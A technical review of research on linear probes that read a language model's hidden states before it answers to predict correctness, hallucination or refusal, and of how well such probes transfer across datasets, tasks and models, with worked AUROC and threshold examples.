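# Do probes that predict a language model's behavior before it answers carry over to other tasks and other models?

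## What these predictors are and how transfer is measured

A large language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before it produces the first token, it has already processed the whole question and computed a large set of internal numbers. A pre-generation probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that uses those numbers to predict whether the model will answer correctly, give a wrong or made-up answer, or refuse. The prediction takes very little computation. The operator of a medical chatbot could use it to send questions the model may get wrong to a search tool or a human before the model generates an answer.

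In an early version of this idea, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training signal. They retrained the entire model, whereas most later researchers leave the model frozen and fit only a small classifier, or probe, to the numbers it computes internally. A developer typically fits a probe on one set of questions and one model, then wants to use it on others. Researchers disagree about how often that works, partly because "transfer" refers to several different kinds of reuse.

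### Building a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state. Papers also call this vector an activation, or the residual stream because each layer adds its output to a running sum and passes the sum to the next layer. The vector has 2,048 numbers in the small Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

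Most pre-generation probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In these models, the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last state can reflect the whole prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives two further reasons: this state is one linear step from the model's scores for the first answer token, and it doesn't yet contain any of the answer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) instead averages the states of the last eight prompt tokens.

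Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a simple form of this procedure. They give the model each question and store the hidden state at the question's final token, at several layers. They then let the model answer, without random sampling, and grade each answer against a reference as 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. Next, they use 10,000 trivia questions to pick the layer that best separates correct from wrong answers, and use other questions to fit and test the probe at that layer. Running the model takes nearly all the computation, while fitting the probe takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

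Their fit needs no more than averages. Let $\mu_{\text{true}}$ be the average hidden state over the questions that the model answered correctly, and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average over those it got wrong. The vector from the second average to the first is the difference-of-means direction, which some papers call mean-shift. With $\mu$ as the midpoint between the two averages, a new hidden state $h$ gets the score

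$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}.$$

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. The model answers three questions correctly, with states (4, 7), (5, 5) and (6, 6), and three wrongly, with states (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (3.5, 4). A new question produces the state (6, 4). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (2.5, 0), the dot product with $w$ is 7.5, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 1.5, on the "correct" side. The state (7.5, 1) is far from both groups, but subtracting the midpoint leaves (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12, and the score is zero. The score depends only on a state's position along $w$. A new dataset or model can therefore change every score by shifting the hidden states slightly along $w$, even though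 a much larger shift perpendicular to $w$ would have no effect.

Logistic regression, the other common choice, finds the weights and offset that best fit the labels. It can therefore use coordinates where the groups differ slightly but reliably, and it needs a setting that limits how large the weights grow. The difference-of-means direction has no such setting and ignores how the states scatter around their averages. The two methods can perform similarly. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports accuracies within 2.1 percentage points of each other when both use the same fifty or so labeled examples. Their directions can still differ. When Kazei fitted both to pre-generation states of Qwen3-1.7B to tell coming refusals from coming wrong answers, the two directions were 63 degrees apart. Probes that perform similarly on their own dataset may well perform differently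 on another.

### Good rankings and useless thresholds

Researchers mostly grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. For example, a probe that predicts errors might give two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. It scores the wrong answer higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

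If the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width whose centers are $d'$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a gap of two gives 0.92. As an example of a strong result, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.881 on 444 programming tasks for a probe that reads the hidden state at the last prompt token and predicts whether the model's first attempt will pass.

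AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged, but a threshold chosen beforehand no longer works. Thresholds can also fail when the prompts change. Tsatsos trained pre-generation probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words ("kill a Python process", "kill a person"). A threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts there caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in a second collection. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a threshold to raise false alarms on 5 percent of harmless prompts from one source, but it raised them on 31 percent of XSTest's safe prompts. They had moved that probe over from another model, but the rate was still 27 percent for a probe trained directly on the receiving model, so most of the increase came from the change of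 prompts. The moved probe's AUROC on XSTest was 0.97 despite the false alarms.

Differences in error rate between datasets change what share of a probe's flags are correct, even when its scores do not shift. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B's error rate ranged from 6.2 to 71.5 percent across nine medical question sets. Suppose a probe, at its threshold, flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones on every set. About 91 percent of its flags would be correct on the set with the highest error rate, but only about 21 percent on the set with the lowest, where a reviewer would spend most of the day checking right answers.

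Predicted probabilities can also become inaccurate on a new task, even when the ranking holds up. Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) predictor only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic. It ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.928. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.194, not far from the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 percent. A predictor with arithmetic among its training tasks scored 0.042. An operator who can label a few examples from the new setting can adjust the threshold or rescale the probabilities, but no choice of threshold will fix a bad ranking. That is a fair reason for transfer studies to report AUROC first, though an AUROC of 0.93 doesn't mean a predictor is ready to use.

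### What to compare a transferred probe with

The source is the dataset or model that supplies the training data, and the target is the one that supplies the test data. Suppose a probe trained on trivia questions reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on unseen trivia questions and 0.74 on geography questions. Part of that 0.11 difference may arise because behavior on geography questions is harder to predict. Training a native probe, which is both trained and tested on geography questions, tests this. The target drop is the native probe's score minus the transferred probe's score. If the native probe reaches 0.80, the target drop is 0.06, and only this part of the loss comes from training on trivia instead of geography.

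The measure comes from *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023), which studied language-processing models in general, not probes. In the paper's thought experiment, a model scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on each of two others. Models trained on those two domains would score 80 and 70 on them, respectively. The original model drops 15 points in both cases, but on the second domain it still outscores the model trained there, so its 75 is not a failure of transfer. Across more than 14,000 shifts, Calderon and colleagues found that a large drop from the source score often reflects only a move to a harder domain.

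Retention expresses the same comparison as a share. It is the transferred probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the native probe's AUROC minus 0.5. In the geography example that is 0.24 / 0.30, or 80 percent. Alpman and Altun report close to 99 percent on XSTest, where the transferred probe scored 0.970 and the native one 0.976. The two measures can differ sharply when both probes are weak. If the native probe scores 0.55 and the transferred one 0.53, the target drop is only 0.02, but retention is 60 percent. Neither figure shows that both probes are nearly useless, so the raw scores are needed too. A native probe is also limited by its training data, so a transferred probe trained on more examples can beat the supposed ceiling.

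### What changes between source and target

The smallest shift is to a new dataset of the same kind, such as from short factual questions on all kinds of topics to short factual questions about cities. Researchers often test this by training on all their datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating for each dataset (leave-one-dataset-out). A new task format is a larger shift, such as from recalling an answer to finding it in a passage, or from a one-word reply to a chain of calculations. Jafar and colleagues tested both shifts with the same model, and their probes kept some ranking ability between medical datasets but averaged near 0.5 between medical questions and passage reading. A new format usually brings new topics and a new grading rule too, so several things can change at once.

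The predicted behavior can also differ between training and testing. A probe trained to predict wrong answers might also predict abstention, where the model declines because it doesn't know the answer, or safety refusal, where it declines because it treats the request as harmful. The three behaviors may not share a signal, and studies that grade answers only as correct or incorrect group abstentions with wrong answers. For that reason, Kazei grades answers as correct, refusal, or wrong.

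Finally, the model can change. A successor trained from the same base model keeps the same layers and vector lengths, so Tsatsos could apply each old probe to it without adjustment. A probe can't be applied directly to an unrelated model, since 2,560 weights do not fit a vector of 4,096 numbers. Alpman and Altun first run both models on the same unlabeled sentences, called anchors, and use the paired hidden states to learn how to translate one model's vectors into the other's.

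"Cross-model" can also describe a different experiment. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) give the same question to two models and train a probe on one model's hidden state to predict whether the *other* will answer correctly. The probe is never applied to the second model's states. (They call the model they read the "source", which conflicts with the usage above.) If a trained probe does work on a second model's states, the two models evidently arrange some information in a similar way. Success in the experiment by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues instead shows that a model's errors are at least partly predictable without access to that model. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version with two models of equal size. For one model's successes, a predictor built from that model beat one built from the other, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. For the other model's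 successes, the two predictors did equally well.

### What the label describes, and when the probe reads

A behavior label depends on what a particular model does, such as whether its answer is wrong. A prompt-property label, such as whether a request is harmful, depends only on the prompt and is the same for every model. Tsatsos says the XSTest labels are prompt-property labels: "we measure no model behaviour". High transfer scores between models mean less for such labels, because the right answers do not change with the model. Behavior labels can differ between models, so a probe that predicts the old model's mistakes will be wrong wherever the new model makes different ones. The distinction is not perfectly clear in practice, since the prompt can reveal a good deal about behavior. In the programming study, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657.

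It also matters when a probe reads the hidden states. An answer-reading probe judges an answer that the model has already written, or that the researcher has placed in the prompt, using hidden states over that answer. It has more information than a probe that reads only the question, so its success doesn't show that behavior can be predicted in advance. Kadavath and colleagues separated the two tasks by having models estimate P(IK) from the question alone and P(True), the probability that a specific proposed answer is right. The exact reading position can matter too. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) took probes trained at an appended true/false evaluation token and applied them to the end of the text without that token, on the same trivia dataset. The signal carried over on Gemma-2-2b, but fell to near chance on Llama-3.2-3b and showed no significant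 effect on Qwen-2.5-3b.

Researchers interpret the evidence on pre-generation probes in three ways. Some think a model carries a general signal of whether it will succeed or fail, so a probe trained on varied trivia, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did, can also work on quite different questions. Others think each kind of task has its own signal, so a probe trained on one kind fails on the next, even if it predicted well on the first. A third group doubts both views and thinks the probe mostly detects how hard or unusual the question is, and learns little about the model that will answer it.

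## The case for one general signal

If a model computes a general estimate of whether it will succeed, a probe trained on one varied set of questions should detect that estimate and still work on other kinds of questions. Researchers usually train on trivia, because it covers many topics and has short answers that a program can grade. Most of the evidence for a general signal therefore comes from predictors trained on trivia and tested on something else.

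### The first transfer tests

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK), their question-only predictor, on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They then tested their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on four kinds of task that were not in this training: arithmetic, writing Python functions, filling in the missing word of a story passage (LAMBADA), and grade-school math word problems (GSM8K).

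The predictor scored an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen trivia. On new tasks, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on Python, 0.624 on GSM8K and 0.606 on LAMBADA. All of these scores are above 0.5, so some ranking ability carried over to every task. To measure how much was lost, the researchers trained a second predictor on all the tasks except GSM8K. It scored 0.987 on arithmetic, 0.881 on Python and 0.853 on LAMBADA. The trivia-only predictor's margin above 0.5 was 88 percent of the second predictor's on arithmetic, about half on Python and 30 percent on LAMBADA.

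The second predictor also did better on GSM8K, at 0.752, though neither predictor was trained on it. This may be because varied training isolates a shared signal, or simply because arithmetic and code resemble math word problems more than trivia does.

Another result is harder to explain by resemblance between tasks. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18 percent. It rose to 78 percent when they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The predictor had trained only on bare questions, yet it responded to an answer the model could look up instead of recall. P(IK) also rose as hints for GSM8K problems included more of a correct solution. Flawed solutions gave lower scores than correct ones, and hints from a different problem reduced P(IK), so the predictor wasn't simply responding to longer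 prompts.

But Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model, which may have created a general estimate that the original model did not have. A probe on a frozen model avoids this problem. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a probe on Llama 2 7B, a small nonlinear network that took the hidden state at the last token of the query as input. Three automatic measures were used to label the model's responses as faithful or hallucinated (containing made-up or unsupported content) across 15 kinds of task, including summarization, translation and dialogue. Within these tasks, the probe predicted the label with an average accuracy of 84 percent.

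How well the probes transferred depended heavily on the task. A probe trained on question answering was right 73 percent of the time on unseen question-answering datasets and 79 percent on ANAH, a separately annotated collection of hallucinations. Its accuracy fell to 65 percent on translation. A probe trained on translation reached 74 percent on unseen translation datasets but only 38 percent on question answering. Ji and colleagues concluded that internal states share features within a task but not across tasks.

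That conclusion may be too strong. Hallucination rates differed a lot between their tasks, and they don't report AUROC for these tests, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 38 percent came from a misplaced threshold. Their results are decent evidence for a general signal within question answering but poor evidence for anything broader.

### A direction learned from trivia

The strongest evidence for a general signal comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who used frozen models, the simplest possible probe and AUROC throughout. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each one, they fitted a pre-generation probe on TriviaQA by the difference-of-means method, then applied it unchanged to five other datasets:

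- Notable People asks for a person's year of birth.
- Cities asks which country a city is in.
- Medals asks which country won gold in a given event at a given Olympics.
- The arithmetic set has questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and three-digit multiplications.
- GSM8K has the math word problems that Kadavath and colleagues used.

None of the datasets is multiple-choice, because lucky guesses would blur the line between questions that a model can and can't answer.

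The researchers compared the probe with two other predictors. The first is a classifier that uses only the text of the question, not the tested model's hidden states. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each question into 3,072 numbers, and a logistic regression learns from TriviaQA which questions the tested model gets right. The second is stated confidence. Before the model answers, the researchers ask it how likely it is to be correct, as a percentage. The table gives the AUROC of all three predictors for three of the six models.

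| Model | Predictor | TriviaQA | Notable People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| | Question text | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.528 | 0.623 | 0.558 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
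| | Question text | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.449 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.913 | 0.665 | 0.598 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| | Question text | 0.807 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.400 | 0.622 | 0.584 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.758 | 0.517 | 0.531 | 0.513 |

The probe came first in 22 of the 24 comparisons across all six models and the four unseen datasets other than GSM8K. The text classifier beat it on Medals for Qwen, and stated confidence beat it on arithmetic for the 70B model. In the 70B model, the probe read layer 76 of 80 because that layer did best on trivia. At layer 32 its arithmetic score was 0.979, but an operator would need labeled arithmetic problems to find that layer. On GSM8K, no predictor scored above 0.601 for any model. Either problems with several steps need a different signal,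 or the end of the prompt is too early to tell how they will turn out. The model's state at that point probably does hold useful information, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that pre-generation probes trained on math and coding problems, including GSM8K, predict success.

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, and for all six when it used boosted decision trees, a more flexible method than logistic regression. This result is a large part of the case for the probe, because the text classifier's advantage did not carry over to Cities. TriviaQA questions vary in topic and wording, and a model's errors tend to cluster. If a model often fails on questions about old television shows, a classifier can learn that from the text alone. Such knowledge is useless on Cities, where every question has the same wording and only the name changes. There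 the text classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.71, while the probe scored between 0.73 and 0.88. The probe must have picked up something in the hidden states that the text classifier did not learn from trivia, either the model's chance of recalling the answer or only how well known the city is.

The probe and the text classifier differ most on arithmetic. The text classifier scored between 0.337 and 0.528, and for most models it was worse than guessing. The probe scored at least 0.782 for every model, even though its training involved no calculation. Kadavath and colleagues had also found good transfer from trivia to arithmetic and poor transfer to GSM8K, using other models and a quite different method. That agreement makes it less likely that either result is specific to one setup.

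The comparison with the text classifier changes two things at once, though. The probe has different inputs, and it is fitted more simply than the logistic regression, which adjusts 3,072 weights to suit the trivia questions. Simpler fits often transfer better. For example, the decision trees beat the logistic regression on TriviaQA for every model but did worse on Notable People, Cities and Medals. A simpler fit could therefore explain some of the probe's advantage. Computing a difference-of-means direction on the text embeddings would have settled this, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't report one.

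For five of the six models, the probe scored higher on Cities than on TriviaQA, its training set, probably because Cities is easier to predict. The probes ranked well on Cities, but their thresholds did not carry over. For Ministral 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on Cities, but with a threshold chosen on trivia its accuracy there was 50 percent, no better than guessing. A probe trained on Cities reached 77 percent.

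### Asking the model instead

Stated confidence predicts poorly in the table, and for Llama 3.1 8B it is close to useless. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had the model type out a percentage. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask the model whether it can answer a question correctly and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, which is finer information than a typed percentage. Without any special training, the AUROC on factual questions was 0.519 for a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters, 0.724 for the 7B model and 0.819 for the 32B model. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, because the questions and prompts differ. Still, a probe's lead over a typed percentage doesn't establish the same lead over other forms of self-report.

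Training can improve these self-reports, and the improvement also spreads beyond trivia. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, then moved the original's weights toward those of the copies that answered correctly and whose "yes" or "no" matched whether they got the answer right. The gap in self-reports between right and wrong answers rose from 0.20 to 0.93 standard deviations for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 0.04 to 0.92 for Gemma 3 4B. If the underlying scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, the Qwen result corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.74.

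The training used only English TriviaQA questions, but Park and colleagues report gains on other datasets and in other languages. They also taught models a set of invented facts before the trivia training. After the trivia training, the models were better at reporting which of the invented facts they knew, though they had never practiced judging them. This effect would be surprising if each body of knowledge had its own signal. As with P(IK), however, the evidence comes from retrained models. It shows that general self-assessment is easy to teach, but it doesn't show that a frozen model already has this ability.

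### How much data the direction needs

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also varied the number of trivia questions used to compute the direction. It worked well with 160 questions, and with 2,560 it worked as well as with all 48,540. They take this as evidence for a simple linear signal, since a more complex one should need more examples. An operator may therefore need to label only a few hundred answers.

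The result is weaker evidence for generality, because the method only estimates two averages and would find a strong but superficial difference between the two groups just as quickly. The failures are more informative. On GSM8K, performance stayed near chance no matter how many trivia questions were used to compute the direction, so a shortage of data isn't the problem there. Arithmetic needed the most examples, probably because the part of the trivia direction relevant to it is small compared with the noise.

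The larger models needed fewer examples, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest and most consistent in Llama 3.3 70B. The trivia direction's scores only partly support this. The 70B model scored highest on TriviaQA and led clearly on Medals, with 0.770 against 0.680 for the next best model, but it came fifth of six on both Notable People and arithmetic, and last on GSM8K. A wider test, in which the researchers trained a direction on each dataset and tried it on all the others, supports the claim better. Directions transferred well between more pairs of datasets in the 70B model than in any other model.

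One large model can't establish a trend, especially when it differs from the small ones in training as well as size. Kadavath and colleagues have better evidence because they trained four models with the same design, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that transfer from trivia to arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA generally improved with size. If that holds for frozen probes on current models, the case for a general signal should get stronger over time, and failures in small models will be weak evidence about large ones.

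### Predicting what the answer will be

A hidden state might reveal more than correctness in advance. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the state at the last prompt token to predict several other behaviors. In their main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B writes an explanation before it picks an answer, and the probe predicts which answer it will pick. If the probe's confidence passes a threshold, the system returns the predicted answer and skips the explanation. Otherwise the model continues as usual. The threshold was set so that at least 90 percent of the predictions that passed it were right on a validation set. Across 27 datasets, this method cut the computation needed to run the model by 65 percent on average, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 percentage points on any dataset.

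Ashok and May then tested probes on unseen datasets, for multiple-choice questions and for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They trained each probe on all the other datasets of the same kind. The probes still worked, and the average saving rose to 81 percent, but the average loss of accuracy also rose, to 2.3 points. These increases suggest that the probes were too confident on the new datasets and stopped the model too often, which is the familiar threshold problem.

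This is good evidence that information about a whole answer is present before the first word, in a form that carries over between datasets. It isn't evidence for a general *correctness* signal, because a probe can predict that a model will choose option B without any information about whether B is right. Ashok and May also predicted whether the model would decline to answer, break a required format or give a low-confidence answer. When those probes passed the threshold, they were usually right. They passed it for 83 percent of requests on WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and harmless requests, but only about 4 percent of the time for low-confidence answers. The tests on unseen datasets did not include these behaviors, so they don't show whether such probes transfer.

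When Ashok and May tried to predict wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions, accuracy was near random even when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. They suggest that a probe can't detect errors that the model itself can't recognize. This conflicts with the results on open questions, but the format may explain much of the difference. They had reduced every question to two options, so a model that doesn't know the answer is still right about half the time.

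Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions on a two-choice test and guesses the rest. It will get 75 percent right. A perfect signal of what the model knows would have an AUROC of only 0.83, because a third of the right answers are lucky guesses, which the signal can't distinguish from wrong answers. Its accuracy would be no higher than that of always predicting "right", unless the researchers first balanced the number of right and wrong answers. A near-random result in this format is therefore weak evidence against a general signal, though it is a reason not to use such a probe on multiple-choice tests.

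### What else the trivia direction may contain

Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt called for an answer in a fixed format. These questions generally had the lowest scores on the trivia direction, below even the questions that the model answered incorrectly. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction measures confidence, and that a model declines to answer only when its confidence is very low. The extreme cases for Mistral 7B on Notable People fit that reading. The highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. But Darwin and Einstein are also famous, so the same pattern could come from how well known the person is.

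There is a complication. The researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so those answers helped to determine where it points. Let $p$ be the share of abstentions among the answers labeled wrong. The average for that group is then a mixture of the average state before an abstention and the average state before a failed attempt, and the direction splits into two parts:

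$$w=(1-p)\,(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{attempt}})+p\,(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{abstain}}).$$

If abstentions make up 20 percent of the "wrong" group, and their average lies in the same direction from $\mu_{\text{true}}$ as that of failed attempts but four times as far away, they contribute half the length of $w$. Such a probe would predict abstentions better than mistakes, and a single AUROC would not show the difference. Predicting mistakes matters more to an operator, because the user can already see an "I don't know".

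Abstention is probably not the full explanation, because it can't explain the results for models that always attempted an answer. In an earlier experiment on Gemma models, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe, researchers excluded questions the model refused to answer and still found an internal feature that predicted errors well. The obvious check would be to recompute the trivia direction without the abstentions and repeat the transfer tests.

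The most serious evidence against a single signal also comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who computed a separate direction on each dataset and measured the angles between them. Most of the directions from the smaller datasets were close to perpendicular, whereas a shared signal should make them roughly line up. A question's score on one of these directions therefore barely predicts its score on another. The directions from Cities and Notable People were the main exception, and they were also closer than the rest to the TriviaQA direction.

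The researchers argue that a narrow dataset lets the probe learn cues that correlate with success only in that dataset. On Medals, for instance, such a cue might be the sport or the decade of the Games. TriviaQA is too varied for any one cue to dominate, so averaging leaves something closer to a general signal. This would explain why the trivia direction transferred best overall. It also fits a later result from Jafar and colleagues. Their pre-generation probes for medical questions had an average AUROC of 0.558 on an unseen dataset after training on one source and 0.627 after training on eight, although the probes trained on eight sources also had about eight times as much data.

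On this account, the general signal is real but often smaller than the local cues, and a probe finds it only if its training set is broad enough to cancel those cues out. This is a weaker claim than saying that models have one direction for "I will get this right". The evidence supports it fairly well for short factual questions and, more surprisingly, extends to simple arithmetic. Probes trained on trivia give it almost no support on multi-step problems.

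## The case for separate signals in separate tasks

Some researchers think probes usually fail on new tasks, as trivia probes do on multi-step problems. In their view, a model recalls facts, resolves pronouns and adds numbers by different internal processes, so the signs of a mistake differ between tasks instead of forming one general signal. Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from answer-reading probes, which judge a finished answer, so it can't be applied directly to probes that predict behavior before the model answers.

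### The first cross-task tests

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2 13B on three tasks that require the model to stick to a given text: summarizing news articles, continuing a conversation using a supplied fact, and describing restaurants from lists of attributes. Annotators marked the unsupported parts of each response, and answer-reading probes learned to predict whether a response contained any.

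The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. The "random flagging" column gives the score for flagging responses at random, at the rate that maximizes F1.

| Tested on | Random flagging | Probe from another task | Native probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.65 (restaurants), 0.67 (dialogue) | 0.70 |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.81 (restaurants), 0.84 (summaries) | 0.93 |
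| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.06 (summaries), 0.71 (dialogue) | 0.86 |

CH-Wang and colleagues describe this as a lack of generalization, which fits the restaurant descriptions. On news summaries, though, probes trained on other tasks kept more than 80 percent of the summary probe's margin over random flagging. F1 also depends on a threshold, and the score of 0.06 probably means that the summary probe flagged almost nothing, since it was trained on data where 28 percent of responses contained hallucinations and tested on data where 54 percent did. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, might have shown some transfer there. The results are better evidence that transfer varies than that it is absent.

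### Orgad's argument from the output scores

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with ten datasets and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The datasets range from trivia and film roles to math word problems, pronoun puzzles and the sentiment of movie reviews. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct, native probes at the last answer token averaged an AUROC of 0.87 across the ten datasets.

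The researchers then applied each dataset's probe to the other nine datasets. They recorded the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence for a universal truth signal than it would be with AUROC alone, because the recorded number can never fall below 0.5.

Orgad and colleagues next checked how much of this performance requires a probe. To choose a token, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate. A low logit for the chosen token suggests low confidence, so they used the lowest logit among the answer tokens as a measure of confidence in each answer. This baseline involves no training, so it can't overfit to a dataset. On Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on math.

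Orgad and colleagues subtracted the baseline's AUROC from that of the transferred probes and found that the probes rarely did better. They concluded that the apparent transfer probably comes from information already in the model's output, and that earlier evidence for a universal signal may have been overstated. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that call for similar skills, with probes transferring among the factual recall datasets and among the common-sense reasoning datasets. They therefore propose that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms.

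The comparison is a good test of whether a transferred probe is worth using once the answer exists, but a weaker test of whether a general signal exists. The model computes its logits from its hidden states, so a general confidence signal could affect both the probe and the baseline, and subtracting one score from the other would remove it. The difference also depends on how good the baseline is. On the three common-sense datasets, the baseline scored between 0.48 and 0.54 for Mistral 7B Instruct, so a transferred probe could beat it with a low score. The baseline also needs answer tokens, which don't exist before generation, so a pre-generation probe that only matched it would still be useful.

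Probes transferred from TriviaQA to math but not from math to TriviaQA. This fits neither view well, because probes should transfer in both directions if the tasks share one signal and in neither if the signals are separate. Orgad and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. It may be partly because they had 10,000 training examples for TriviaQA but only about 2,000 for math, fewer than the 4,096 weights in a probe on Llama 3 8B. TriviaQA's greater variety may also have helped its probe. Pre-generation predictors trained on trivia also transferred to simple arithmetic, so the asymmetry may well be real.

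### Seven tasks and the angles between them

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the strongest claim for separate signals. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini on seven datasets:

- Natural Questions (NQ) and SimpleQA contain general factual questions.
- TriviaQA and SQuAD come with a passage to read.
- BioASQ has biology questions.
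- SVAMP has simple arithmetic questions, and GSM8K has longer math word problems.

Another language model graded the answers. The main probes were answer-reading probes, which were logistic regressions on Qwen's last layer at the token that marks the end of the answer. Results were similar at the token before, at an earlier layer and on the other two models.

One study trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested every probe on all seven, using AUROC as the measure. Most probes did much worse on another dataset than the probe trained on that dataset. The TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA probes worked on one another's questions, while the biology and math probes did not transfer well. Orgad and colleagues found a similar grouping by skill, with different models and mostly different datasets.

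Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, which the researchers call near-orthogonal, but the TriviaQA and NQ probes had a similarity above 0.7. Pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. The researchers attribute the transfer failures to low similarity, but it explains only about a third of the variation in transfer.

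They also tested whether the probes use the same numbers in Qwen's hidden state. They trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so each probe uses only some of the 3,584 numbers. The sparse probes predicted about as well as the ordinary ones. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15 percent of their selected numbers, while the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30 percent.

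Low overlap doesn't by itself show that two tasks use separate signals. When several numbers in a hidden state carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Two sparse probes trained on different halves of TriviaQA might therefore overlap only partly. Without measuring that overlap, it's hard to say how much of the gap between 15 and 100 percent comes from the change of task.

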